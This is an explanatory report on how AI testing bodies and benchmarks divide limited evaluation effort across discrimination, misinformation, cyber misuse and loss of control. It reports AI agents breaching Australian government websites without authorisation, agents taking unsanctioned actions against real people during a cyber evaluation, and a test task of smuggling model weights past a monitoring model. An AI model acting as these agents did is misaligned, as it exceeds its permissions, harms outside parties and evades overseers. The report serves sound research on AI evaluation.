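# Allocating limited AI evaluation effort across harms that cannot be measured on one scale

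## The problem: one testing budget and four unlike harms

An AI evaluation is an organised test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how it affects its users. Companies evaluate their own products, and several governments have also set up testing bodies. The UK set up the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have followed (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

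An AI testing body has to use the same pool of staff, computing power, outside experts and access to models to look for harms with very little in common, such as a chatbot that gives poorer teenagers different career advice and an AI agent that breaks into a government website. There is no agreed unit for comparing these harms, yet time spent testing for one leaves less time for the other.

### What an evaluation is, and what comes of it

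Evaluators use four main methods. One is the automated test set, in which they give a model hundreds of questions or small tasks and a program scores the answers. The AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two such sets, one each in chemistry and biology, with more than 280 open-ended questions apiece. People with doctorates in the relevant fields scored roughly 40 to 50%. These tests are broad and fairly shallow, and evaluators use them partly to decide what to test in more depth.

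Expert red-teaming is one way to test a model in depth. Specialists pose as attackers and try to make the model do what its developer has trained it to refuse. The institute tested two models released six months apart, looking for a way past their defences against biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes of expert time for the first model and more than seven hours for the second.

Human-participant studies measure how a model changes what people can do or how it affects them. In one study, non-experts using a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with a group using only the internet. Other studies are randomised trials of effects on users, such as whether they become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

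Agent tasks test AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser and can plan and carry out many steps with little human direction. Testers may have an agent attack a cyber range, which is a mock network of computers, and see how far it gets. In late 2025, models still failed at most of the harder stages of the AI Security Institute's ranges. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that by the spring of 2026 two models had completed one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

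Test results protect people only when somebody acts on them, so a test's value depends a good deal on who pays attention to its findings. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as "not a regulator", declined to certify any system as safe, and left release decisions with the companies. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains that the Institute's findings go to developers, who can use them to strengthen safeguards or decide how to release a model, and to policymakers and national security officials.

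Test scores also don't measure harm directly. In 2025 the best models completed, on average, half of the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, but that figure doesn't show how many companies will lose data. The institute itself cautions that its evaluations leave out some of what determines real-world impact. The scores also come in different forms (a pass rate, hours of expert effort, an odds ratio), so they couldn't be added together even if the harms were comparable.

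### Four harm areas

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, defines *discrimination* as unequal treatment of people by AI systems, often on the basis of race, gender or another sensitive characteristic. Researchers at the British institute produced an example in 2023 by having a language model give career advice to fictional teenagers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and mostly recommended becoming a historian.

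*Misinformation* here covers both false or misleading material that AI systems produce by mistake and deliberate disinformation. The MIT survey treats these as separate risks, but this report groups them because both cause harm through false beliefs. In one example of disinformation, the institute's researchers asked a model to invent a social media user for a simulated network. The persona was highly convincing, and the researchers judged that one person could expand it into thousands of personas with minimal time and effort.

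*Cyber misuse* means people using AI to break into, damage or steal from computer systems. One example is a novice who gets a model to find a flaw in a company's software and then copies its customer records. In 2023 the institute and the security firm Trail of Bits divided an attack into tasks like these and had experts judge how well models did each one. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks. Models have since improved, and in 2025 the institute tested the first one to complete a task that normally requires ten or more years of experience.

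*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against their operators' wishes in ways people cannot stop or correct. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government health statistics website. Observers thought this was the first time an AI agent had hacked a government system on its own, according to *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agent did not reach individuals' medical records and that the Australian government heard about the breach almost three months later. The incident is more a precursor to loss of control than a full case of it, because the agent went where it had no permission to go, but nothing suggests that people had lost the power to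 shut it down.

The borders between these areas are conventions. The institute ran its fake-persona test as part of its work on cyber misuse. In July 2026, during what the institute thought was a routine cyber evaluation, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* records that investigators found no resulting real-world harm. But a test for one harm area produced some of the best available evidence on another, which is a reason to be cautious about budgets that assign each hour of testing to a single area.

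| | Discrimination | Misinformation | Cyber misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is hurt** | Members of the groups a system treats worse | People who believe the falsehood, and those who live with their decisions | Owners and users of the systems under attack | So far, outsiders whom an agent happens to target; at worst, nearly everyone |
| **Already happening?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small incidents only |
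| **Worst case** | Entrenched unfairness across many institutions | Breakdown of shared facts and of democratic norms | Failure of essential services, with very large losses | Catastrophe that nobody can reverse |
| **Past frequencies** | Plentiful for a model's outputs, thinner for their effects | Patchy; exposure is easier to count than belief | Attacks leave records, but AI's share is hard to isolate | A few months of small incidents; none for the worst case |
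| **Natural unit** | Gap in error rates or outcomes between groups | False beliefs | Money and hours of outage | Lives, or irreversible outcomes |

The bottom row causes much of the trouble. A gap between groups only compares them, so it can shrink without reducing harm. A developer could close the career-advice gap by giving affluent teenagers worse advice, and nobody would be better off. Counting false beliefs treats a wrong date for a film the same as a wrong date for an election. Money is easier to add up, although a loss that is negligible for a bank can put a small firm out of business. Lives can also be added up, but "irreversible" describes a kind of outcome rather than an amount.

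These harms also fall on different people. The MIT researchers' panel rated health care as highly exposed to discrimination, the information sector to disinformation, and national security to weapons and cyberattacks. So when a testing body chooses which harms to test for, it is also choosing, to some extent, whom to protect.

The same survey used several measures to define "catastrophic". An outcome counted if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or "civilization-scale" harm to things like privacy or democratic norms. All four harms could in principle meet this definition, but in very different ways. The damage from discrimination and misinformation would more probably build up over years than happen within a week.

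Loss of control differs most from the other harms in that it has no past frequency to measure. A tester can ask a model the career question a thousand times and count the results. Agents that exceed their authority now have a short but growing public record. *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026) describes a further intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed at the start of October. But testers cannot derive the rate of an unrecoverable incident from a series of small, recoverable ones. Expert opinion does not supply that rate either. In its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, ASIS International notes that some experts call loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to worry about.

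### What is scarce

In early 2024 the British institute had about two dozen researchers and said that it could not evaluate every released model. It chose which to test by rough signs of danger, such as how much computing power had gone into training a model and how widely available it would be. The institute has grown since, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri still call its technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn against stretching them too thin. Managers also cannot move staff freely between harms, because someone who can analyse a network intrusion may not be able to run a randomised trial on voters.

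Computing power is the second constraint, and it has tightened. *Optimal stopping*, an August 2026 paper from the AI Security Institute, reports that some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Testing with too few tokens can make an agent look less capable than it is, especially if the agent is new. The institute's solution is a software tool that stops all or part of an evaluation once more trials would add little. On public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without affecting the score estimates. It saves less when the original plan had few trials to spare. Rare and dangerous behaviour also takes more computing power to test for, because the tool requires extra data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, in case a single rare success is what the testers are looking for.

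Testing time before release is also short, because developers are releasing models faster while tests are taking longer. A finding that arrives after launch cannot affect the decision to launch.

The institute also depends on leading laboratories to let it test models before release, which they do voluntarily, since it has no legal power to make them. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and was meant to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already held back one model, Mythos 5.1, so Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the news as the institute's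 second blow that month. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, and The Straits Times carried the story in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

Even a period that short could matter, because the two companies had launched three models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. If the institute had not examined them by then, no later change of policy could restore the chance to do so before release. The institute kept working, and on 28 September it published an evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. But it had lost its say over which models it could examine and when.

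Losing access also affects the four harm areas unevenly. Anyone who can use a public chatbot can repeat the career-advice experiment. The institute has tested what models can do in a cyberattack with the developers' safety filters switched off, which requires the developers' agreement. During those 17 days, a sensible manager might have moved some people from cyber misuse to discrimination, even though neither harm had become more or less serious.

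### Three questions that get mixed up

Arguments about testing priorities often go wrong because the people in them are answering different questions.

Which harm is worst depends on how much damage each could do, how likely it is, and how to weigh deaths against unfairness or lost money. If one person is most worried about losing control of advanced AI because it would be irreversible, and another about biased systems because they are treating people badly today, no test result would settle their disagreement.

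Others ask which harm most deserves public spending, and the answer depends partly on what the money can achieve. A government could, without contradicting itself, decide that cyber misuse was the gravest of the four harms and then spend nearly all its money on repairing old hospital computers and very little on testing models.

A testing body has the narrower task of deciding which harm most deserves the next hour of testing. The answer depends on what the hour is likely to reveal, whether someone else has already found it out, and whether anyone would act differently as a result. Suppose several hundred runs have established the career-advice gap beyond reasonable doubt. Another hundred would only refine the estimate of its size. The discrimination is just as bad as before, and the case for paying someone to fix it is stronger, but there is almost no reason to run that test for another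 hour.

The institute's stopping tool applies the same reasoning within a single evaluation, allocating trials where uncertainty remains. This works because the evaluators set precision targets for scores of a known kind. Testing bodies choose between harm areas whenever they draw up a work plan, but nobody has a rule for whether it is better to halve the uncertainty about a gap between groups or to slightly reduce the uncertainty about whether an agent would resist correction.

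The rest of this report is about this last question, concerning the next hour of testing. Answering it requires some judgement of importance, because the value of an hour's testing depends partly on how much is at stake in the decision it might change. It does not require a complete ranking of harms by severity.

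## How testing effort is divided now

Evidence about how testers divide their effort comes from the priorities that governments announce and the tests that researchers can find and count. Neither shows how many hours or how much money testers spend on each harm. A testing body can list six priorities and spend most of its time on one. A researcher who counts questions gives a multiple-choice item about stereotypes the same weight as a simulated break-in that takes hours to run.

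### The UK institute's six areas

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six risk areas. Cyber misuse covers people using AI to attack computer systems, and criminal misuse covers people using it to commit other crimes, such as embezzlement. Dual-use science covers models whose scientific skill has both beneficial and dangerous uses. Autonomous systems covers AI that escalates out of control or does harm without meaningful human oversight. Human influence covers AI that manipulates or deceives people, and societal resilience covers problems that emerge as advanced AI spreads through the economy.

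Two of the four harm areas in this report, cyber misuse and loss of control, each have their own team. Misinformation is partly covered. The human influence team studies deliberate deception, but no team is clearly responsible for ordinary errors, such as a model getting a medical fact wrong. Discrimination is not mentioned by name, though some of it might come under societal resilience, which is a very broad category.

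When choosing what to work on, the institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and for risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse. It also favours work on solutions that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver. It doesn't present these factors as scores to add up or as fixed cut-offs, and it doesn't explain what happens when they conflict.

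Discrimination would probably score poorly on these factors even if everyone at the institute thought it as serious as a cyberattack. A model from 2023 could already steer poorer teenagers away from careers in diplomacy, so the problem doesn't depend on the most advanced systems, and a university can test for it without a government's help. The factors therefore combine two questions, which harm is worst and where a government body should spend its next hour. A testing body has good reason to ask both, but a reader who sees only the final list of harms can't tell whether the institute left one off because it was minor or because others could study it.

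The list also doesn't show how much the depth of testing varies. For cyber misuse, the institute had built more than 80 automated evaluations by the time it wrote the agenda. It also used what it calls expert probing, in which cyber and AI specialists work with a model to find the upper limit of what it can do. For autonomous systems, it broke the ability of a system to copy itself across the internet into smaller skills and wrote 50 tasks to measure them. In one task, an AI system has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job, without a second language model detecting this.

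Its tests for criminal misuse were much simpler. The institute and other parts of government wrote questions asking for help with crimes, ran reworded versions of them on several models, and had a language model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The institute acknowledges that the tests used only text, gave the model one question at a time, and measured whether it would comply rather than how much it would help a criminal. Criminal misuse and autonomous systems are each one item on the list of priorities, but their tests differed a great deal.

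### The renaming of February 2025

The institute was originally meant to cover discrimination. When Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023, he promised that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Although this narrowed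 the institute's remit, Kyle also gave it a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on ordinary crime.

Kyle dropped bias on the grounds that the department was dealing with it elsewhere. The letter named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations across the economy adopt AI safely. A testing body is right to consider whether others are already working on a harm, because that affects how much another hour of its own work would add.

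As Kyle described them, the two programmes don't do what the institute did. Supporting a better method for removing bias from a hiring tool is useful, but it doesn't show how the next general-purpose model will treat poorer applicants. Neither programme, as described, includes a team to examine new models from the leading companies before release. The argument would have been stronger if Kyle had named another body that does this.

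In a written statement the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said instead that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise or the institute's own career-advice experiment, though few people there may have worked on bias. The Independent reported that Kyle insisted the institute's work "won't change". If that was right, the announcement moved hardly any staff and mainly affected what the institute could take up later.

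Critics objected on different grounds. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and said it was unclear whether the government still had any plan to deal with such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the change downgraded ethical considerations. Both were objecting to how effort is divided, and Birtwistle's doubt about a plan directly addresses the weak point in Kyle's reason.

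The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, was more worried about the harms that stayed on the list. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), did not mention bias in the institute's statement. Khlaaf warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could lead to military AI systems being declared safe before they were ready, and argued that safety evaluation must be insulated from partnerships with industry. Kyle, by contrast, presented partnerships with the leading companies as a strength. Moving staff back to discrimination would not address Khlaaf's objection, because a testing body could still examine the right harms badly.

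### Washington and Brussels

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and as of late 2026 is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, calls it "tiny" and puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

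The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since doubled as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

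The centre has stopped publishing its research, which is the bigger obstacle to learning what it tests. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. One of the few recent clues to its testing is DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre and released in October 2026. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered half of the questions correctly. The best answered roughly 67% correctly. In most cases where models identified a possible harmful use for the information, they still answered.

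Scale asked which area related to national security the partners should begin with, and the government picked chemistry, according to a company executive in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale's question had therefore already limited the choice to national security. One benchmark is weak evidence about a whole programme, but it suggests the same priorities as the British list.

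The European Union instead tells companies what to examine. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, names four "systemic risks". The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, lists them as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The centre recommends testing in tiers and reserving the more rigorous and costly evaluations for some models.

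Discrimination is not among the four, although the code includes discriminatory bias in a longer list of model traits that can contribute to a systemic risk. All three governments are concerned about chemical and biological weapons, which this report leaves out of its four harm areas. Testers working on cyber misuse and loss of control therefore compete for money with weapons specialists as well as with each other.

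The three similar lists should not be counted as independent judgments, because the British institute works with the US government and with an international network of similar institutes, and governments everywhere are used to thinking about threats to national security. Agreement among the lists is some evidence about what security officials fear, but much weaker evidence that discrimination matters less.

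### What six public benchmarks contain

In 2025, researchers sorted all 194,955 questions in six public benchmarks (published question sets that anyone can use to score a model) by the categories in the EU code. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which puts this kind of sorting on a public dashboard, treats the 2025 study as the closest related work.

The researchers sorted the questions into thirteen capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do). A question could receive more than one label. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The researchers then tried three language models on the same sample and used the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full set.

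Gemini tagged 54% of the questions as tests of hallucination, a model's tendency to present falsehoods as fact, and 29% as tests of discriminatory bias. It found 31 questions on offensive cyber skills and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or doing AI research, the abilities that most worry people concerned about loss of control.

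The researchers counted 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, as covering loss of control. That count is generous, because Gemini had classified 813 of them under misalignment with human intent, and the researchers observed that these mostly ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams. Answering such questions correctly doesn't show that a model will let people switch it off. Excluding those 813 leaves 31 questions.

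These numbers look like a devastating verdict on AI testing. Several features of the study make them much less so.

The researchers chose the six benchmarks because large developers cite them most often in public documents. Four are general tests of knowledge or reasoning. The largest, MMLU, consists of academic and professional exam questions and supplies 59% of the total. Only two were written to look for a harm: BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A different selection could have given a very different picture, because other publicly available safety tests exist. *An Open Pipeline* lists some that measure whether models keep refusing harmful requests under pressure and others that measure the safety of agents.

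BBQ alone supplies 30% of all the questions and about 97% of those on bias. Without it, the share of questions about bias would have dropped from 29% to roughly 1%. The apparent attention to discrimination therefore comes almost entirely from one large, widely used test. BBQ covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western point of view, and might not catch a model that gives poorer teenagers different career advice.

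The figure for hallucination has a similar weakness. About 88,600 of the questions come from MMLU, and 738 come from TruthfulQA, which was designed to draw out falsehoods. The researchers included MMLU because they counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, but getting an exam question wrong isn't the same as spreading misinformation.

The method of counting also matters because it can change the ranking. When the researchers averaged across benchmarks to keep MMLU from outweighing the smaller ones, hallucination rose to 62% and bias fell from second to third, at 17%, behind unreliable performance at 31%. Their tables also give different counts for Gemini's classifications, with 104,640 questions under hallucination in one and 106,680 in another, but that gap is too small to change the overall picture.

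Gemini agreed well with the experts overall, but the check shows little about whether it can recognise questions in the rarest categories. If Gemini was right that only 31 of nearly 195,000 questions concern cyberattacks, the sample of 597 most likely contained none. The zeros are still believable, because an agent answering an exam question has no supervisor and nothing to hide, so the question can't reveal whether it would hide its actions from a supervisor.

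Most importantly, the number of questions doesn't measure effort. Adding the British institute's 50 self-replication tasks to the six benchmarks would raise the total by less than 0.03%. But staff often have to build mock websites and networks for such evaluations, and each run can use a great deal of computing power, while a multiple-choice question costs almost nothing to ask again. Measuring where the effort goes would require data on staff hours and computing bills, which the study doesn't have.

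### What developers and outside researchers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, avoided some of these problems by looking at published evaluations instead of individual questions. In the later version of the paper, they examined 186 reports that developers issued with their own models and 248 sources published after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each report on seven kinds of social impact, including bias, unequal performance across groups, privacy and environmental cost. Scores ran from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand and interpret the result.

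Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Some of that difference probably comes from how the researchers found their material. They searched for outside papers that evaluated each impact, so a paper found under "bias" was almost certain to describe a bias test in some detail, while a developer's launch report scored zero for every subject it left out. The scores are a fair comparison of what a reader can learn from each kind of source, but a less fair comparison of how much effort each group puts into testing.

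Reuel and colleagues also concluded that developers' reporting on bias had declined. The best support comes from Meta, which reported bias tests in detail for its early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one. The average across all developers fluctuated more, falling to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024 and then reaching 1.09 a year later, the highest since early 2023. The 1.09 figure is based on 11 models, so it may reflect which companies happened to release models that summer.

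The ten interviews help to explain the pattern. One person at a commercial developer said bias was "not a priority right now", partly because of the political climate. The same person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Toxic content received more attention than bias, which another interviewee said was because companies see it as a threat to their reputation. None of these people described weighing the seriousness of one harm against another.

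The study can't show how much testing discrimination gets compared with cyber misuse or loss of control, because it left out the last two. The researchers looked at reports from the British institute and from METR and Apollo Research, two independent groups that test advanced models, but excluded them as outside the study's subject. The tests a study finds depend on the material it covers, whether that is social impact evaluations or exam questions.

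The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of whether its models can do AI research on their own and whether they scheme against their users or developers. The six benchmarks had no questions on AI research, so at least one large developer was testing for something that the public question sets missed.

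The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that more companies were evaluating severe risks, but that the range of risks remained narrow and outside reviews were "far from independent". Coverage can also be uneven within a single category such as "weapons", which a tally by category would not show. According to the institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prioritized biological risks, and there was no internal or external evaluation of chemical ones.

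### How far the two kinds of testing diverge

| | Six public benchmarks | UK institute's risk areas | EU code's systemic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination** | 29% of questions, nearly all from one test | None by name; outside its focus since February 2025 | Not one of the four |
| **Misinformation** | 54% of questions, mostly factual exam items | Human influence, for deliberate deception | Harmful manipulation |
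| **Cyber misuse** | 31 questions on attack skills | Cyber misuse | Cyber offence |
| **Loss of control** | 31 questions, leaving out the ethics exams; none on evading oversight | Autonomous systems | Loss of control |

Public benchmarks and government testing emphasize different harms, and the evidence for this is strongest on loss of control. The British institute has a team for it and has written tests of self-replication and covert theft, while the best-known public benchmarks contain nothing comparable. The pattern is the same for cyber misuse. The British government has said explicitly that its institute will not focus on discrimination, whereas outside researchers publish detailed bias tests, a finding Reuel and colleagues reached by a quite different method from the benchmark count.

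The case is weaker for misinformation, where the two sides mostly examine different things. Benchmarks test models for factual errors, while the British institute studies whether models can deliberately mislead people. The evidence is weakest on how much effort each harm receives. It does not support the conclusion that the world spends 29% of its testing effort on discrimination, or that governments spend none on it.

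Part of the divergence between public and private testing has legitimate causes. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Scale's executive gave this as a reason for governments to keep their own tests. The British institute also withholds some of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. There will therefore always be fewer public tests for dangerous abilities than private ones, however much effort goes into them.

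Governments test what requires secrecy and special access, and universities test what anyone can examine with a public chatbot. This division is arguably sensible, but it has weaknesses for both discrimination and loss of control. Most outside researchers can't test a model for discrimination until it is on sale. Before then, the people best placed to check how it treats different groups work for its developer, and developers' reports on this give little detail. For loss of control, the public depends on companies and government bodies whose work it often can't inspect, and the American government body no longer publishes its results.

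## What it means for harms to have no common scale

Suppose investigators have established every relevant fact about two harms. In one, a recruitment tool that many employers use turned down 10,000 qualified applicants in a year because of their ethnic background. In the other, criminals used an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, which stayed down for three days. Doctors cancelled operations, ambulances had to go elsewhere, and several patients suffered lasting damage to their health.

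When it is hard to say which of two harms is worse, people often attribute the difficulty to the lack of a common scale. That phrase can refer to at least four different conditions, and more testing would help with only one of them.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Two harms are *incommensurable* when no single unit measures both. The word comes from geometry, where the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of a square's diagonal in terms of its side. Andersson and Herlitz point out in *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that the two lengths can still be compared, because the diagonal is plainly longer. Some harms can also be compared without a common unit. For example, a chatbot that tells one person the wrong release date for a film does less harm than the hospital attack.

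Harms are *incomparable* when neither is worse and they are not equally bad. This is a stronger condition. If a unit did measure both harms, either one would contain more of it or they would contain the same amount. Incomparable harms therefore cannot have a common unit, but harms without a common unit may still fall into a clear order. (Philosophers use these words inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for what this paragraph calls incomparable.)

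*Uncertainty* is a gap in what people know. Perhaps the hospital attack was much worse than the biased hiring, but the hospital has not yet worked out how many patients the attack hurt. Finding out would settle which harm was worse.

*Disagreement about values* requires at least two people. A health minister might think the hospital attack is far worse, while a discrimination lawyer thinks the opposite. Each could rank all the harms, and even say exactly how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another. The problem arises when they have to agree on one budget.

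To tell these conditions apart, it helps to imagine an official who knows all the facts and answers to nobody, and so faces no uncertainty or disagreement. If the official can rank the two harms but can't say how much worse one is, the harms lack only a common unit. If the official can't rank them and doesn't think them equally bad, the harms may be incomparable. Real testing bodies usually face several of these conditions at once, and they can waste a lot of effort by mistaking one for another. For example, the minister and the lawyer could still disagree after reading the results of another thousand hours of tests.

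Any comparison also has to be made in a particular respect. The hospital attack did more physical damage and the recruitment tool hurt more people, but it is harder to say which was worse overall. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls the respect in which people compare things the "covering consideration". In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she allows that "overall" may stand for nothing more than a list of everything relevant.

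### Why severity scores don't supply a unit

A testing body might try to make up for the lack of a common unit by scoring the severity of every harm from 1 to 5. What it can do with those scores depends on the kind of scale they form. The standard classification of scales comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, written after a British scientific committee had debated for seven years, without agreeing, whether human sensation could be measured. Stevens replied that there are several kinds of measurement, and that each permits different arithmetic.

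On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, the numbers give only an order, so any renumbering that preserves the order is just as good. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal gaps between numbers stand for equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. Converting one interval scale to another means multiplying every value by a positive constant and adding a second constant (x′ = ax + b), which is why 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. On a ratio scale, such as length or a count of deaths, zero means none, so only the size of the unit can change (x′ = ax), and "twice as much" makes sense.

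*Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* (Hand, 1996) explains why this matters. If two numberings are equally legitimate, a conclusion that holds under only one of them must be flawed.

Severity scores are usually ordinal, since nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 4 to 5. If one AI system causes one harm at level 4 and one at level 1, and a second system causes two harms at level 3, the totals are 5 and 6, so the second system looks worse. Relabeling the five levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 would keep them in the same order, but the totals would become 11 and 6, and the first system would look worse.

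Multiplying severity by likelihood has the same problem. A risk with a 20% chance and a severity of 5 scores 1.0, while a risk with a 40% chance and a severity of 3 scores 1.2. The new labels raise the first severity to 20 and leave the second at 3, so the scores become 4.0 and 1.2 and the ranking reverses. An interval scale would not be enough either, because its zero is arbitrary. At severities of 7 and 3, the two risks score 1.4 and 1.2, but moving the zero so that every severity rises by 2 changes the scores to 1.8 and 2.0, which again reverses the ranking. To multiply severity by likelihood, a testing body needs a ratio scale, on which zero means no harm. Health economists tried to build such a scale for illness and death with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

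People multiply ordinal scores anyway, as engineers do in failure mode and effects analysis, a method for ranking the ways a product might fail. Its severity score puts annoyances, the loss of minor functions, the loss of main functions and threats to safety on one scale from 1 to 10, which *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company's formula that adds some scores, multiplies the results, and gives each hazard a total from 1 to 64. In medical physics, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses a product of three scores but concedes that such products, and phrases like "twice the risk", lack formal validity. It warns that the ranking is especially unreliable when severity is high and occurrence is low, a description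 that would probably fit loss of control at its worst.

Being less strict is reasonable when a score's predictions can be checked. Stevens admitted that psychologists often got useful results by averaging ordinal scores, and thought that banning the practice would do no good. Hand describes a school of thought in which a measure needs only to predict well, whatever its numbers represent. A credit score can be defended this way if it predicts missed payments. A total that combines biased hiring with hospital attacks doesn't predict anything anyone could observe, so the same defence doesn't seem to apply.

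Scoring also hides incomparability. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a testing body that gives every harm a number assumes that all harms are comparable. Rabinowicz (2009) notes in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that if two harms are incomparable, even an ordinal scale can't represent how they are related.

### The small-improvement argument

The main reason for thinking that some things are incomparable is a short argument that philosophers call the small-improvement argument. Economists and decision theorists discussed a version about preferences in the 1950s, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz made it central to the debate about values in 1986. Raz's example was a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Applied to the two harms, the argument has three premises:

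1. The biased hiring is not worse than the hospital attack, and the hospital attack is not worse than the biased hiring.
2. A slightly milder attack, in which the hospital gets its computers back half an hour sooner, is less bad than the original attack.
3. The slightly milder attack is not less bad than the biased hiring.

The original attack and the biased hiring are therefore not equally bad. If they were, anything less bad than the attack would also be less bad than the hiring. Since neither harm is worse than the other, none of the three usual relations (worse, less bad or equally bad) holds between them.

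Almost everyone would agree that the milder attack is less bad than the original. The third premise is also plausible, because an official who had struggled for weeks to rank the two harms would sound odd saying that the extra half hour settled the ranking.

The first premise is easier to attack, because one harm may be worse even though people can't tell which. In that case the harms are comparable, and people are only uncertain how they compare. In one of Chang's several replies, a person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. The person knows everything relevant and is the authority on what tastes better to them, so they have nothing left to be uncertain about.

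This works for drinks, but nobody has that kind of authority over whether a hospital attack is worse than biased hiring. A closer parallel is Chang's appointments committee, which studies everything two philosophers have written, consults experts around the world, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The members have positive evidence that neither candidate is ahead, and a sceptic who thinks they are wrong would need to explain why careful people keep making this mistake. A panel could examine two past incidents in the same way. Its conclusion would be much less secure for future harms, above all loss of control, where so many facts are missing that ordinary uncertainty could explain nearly all the difficulty.

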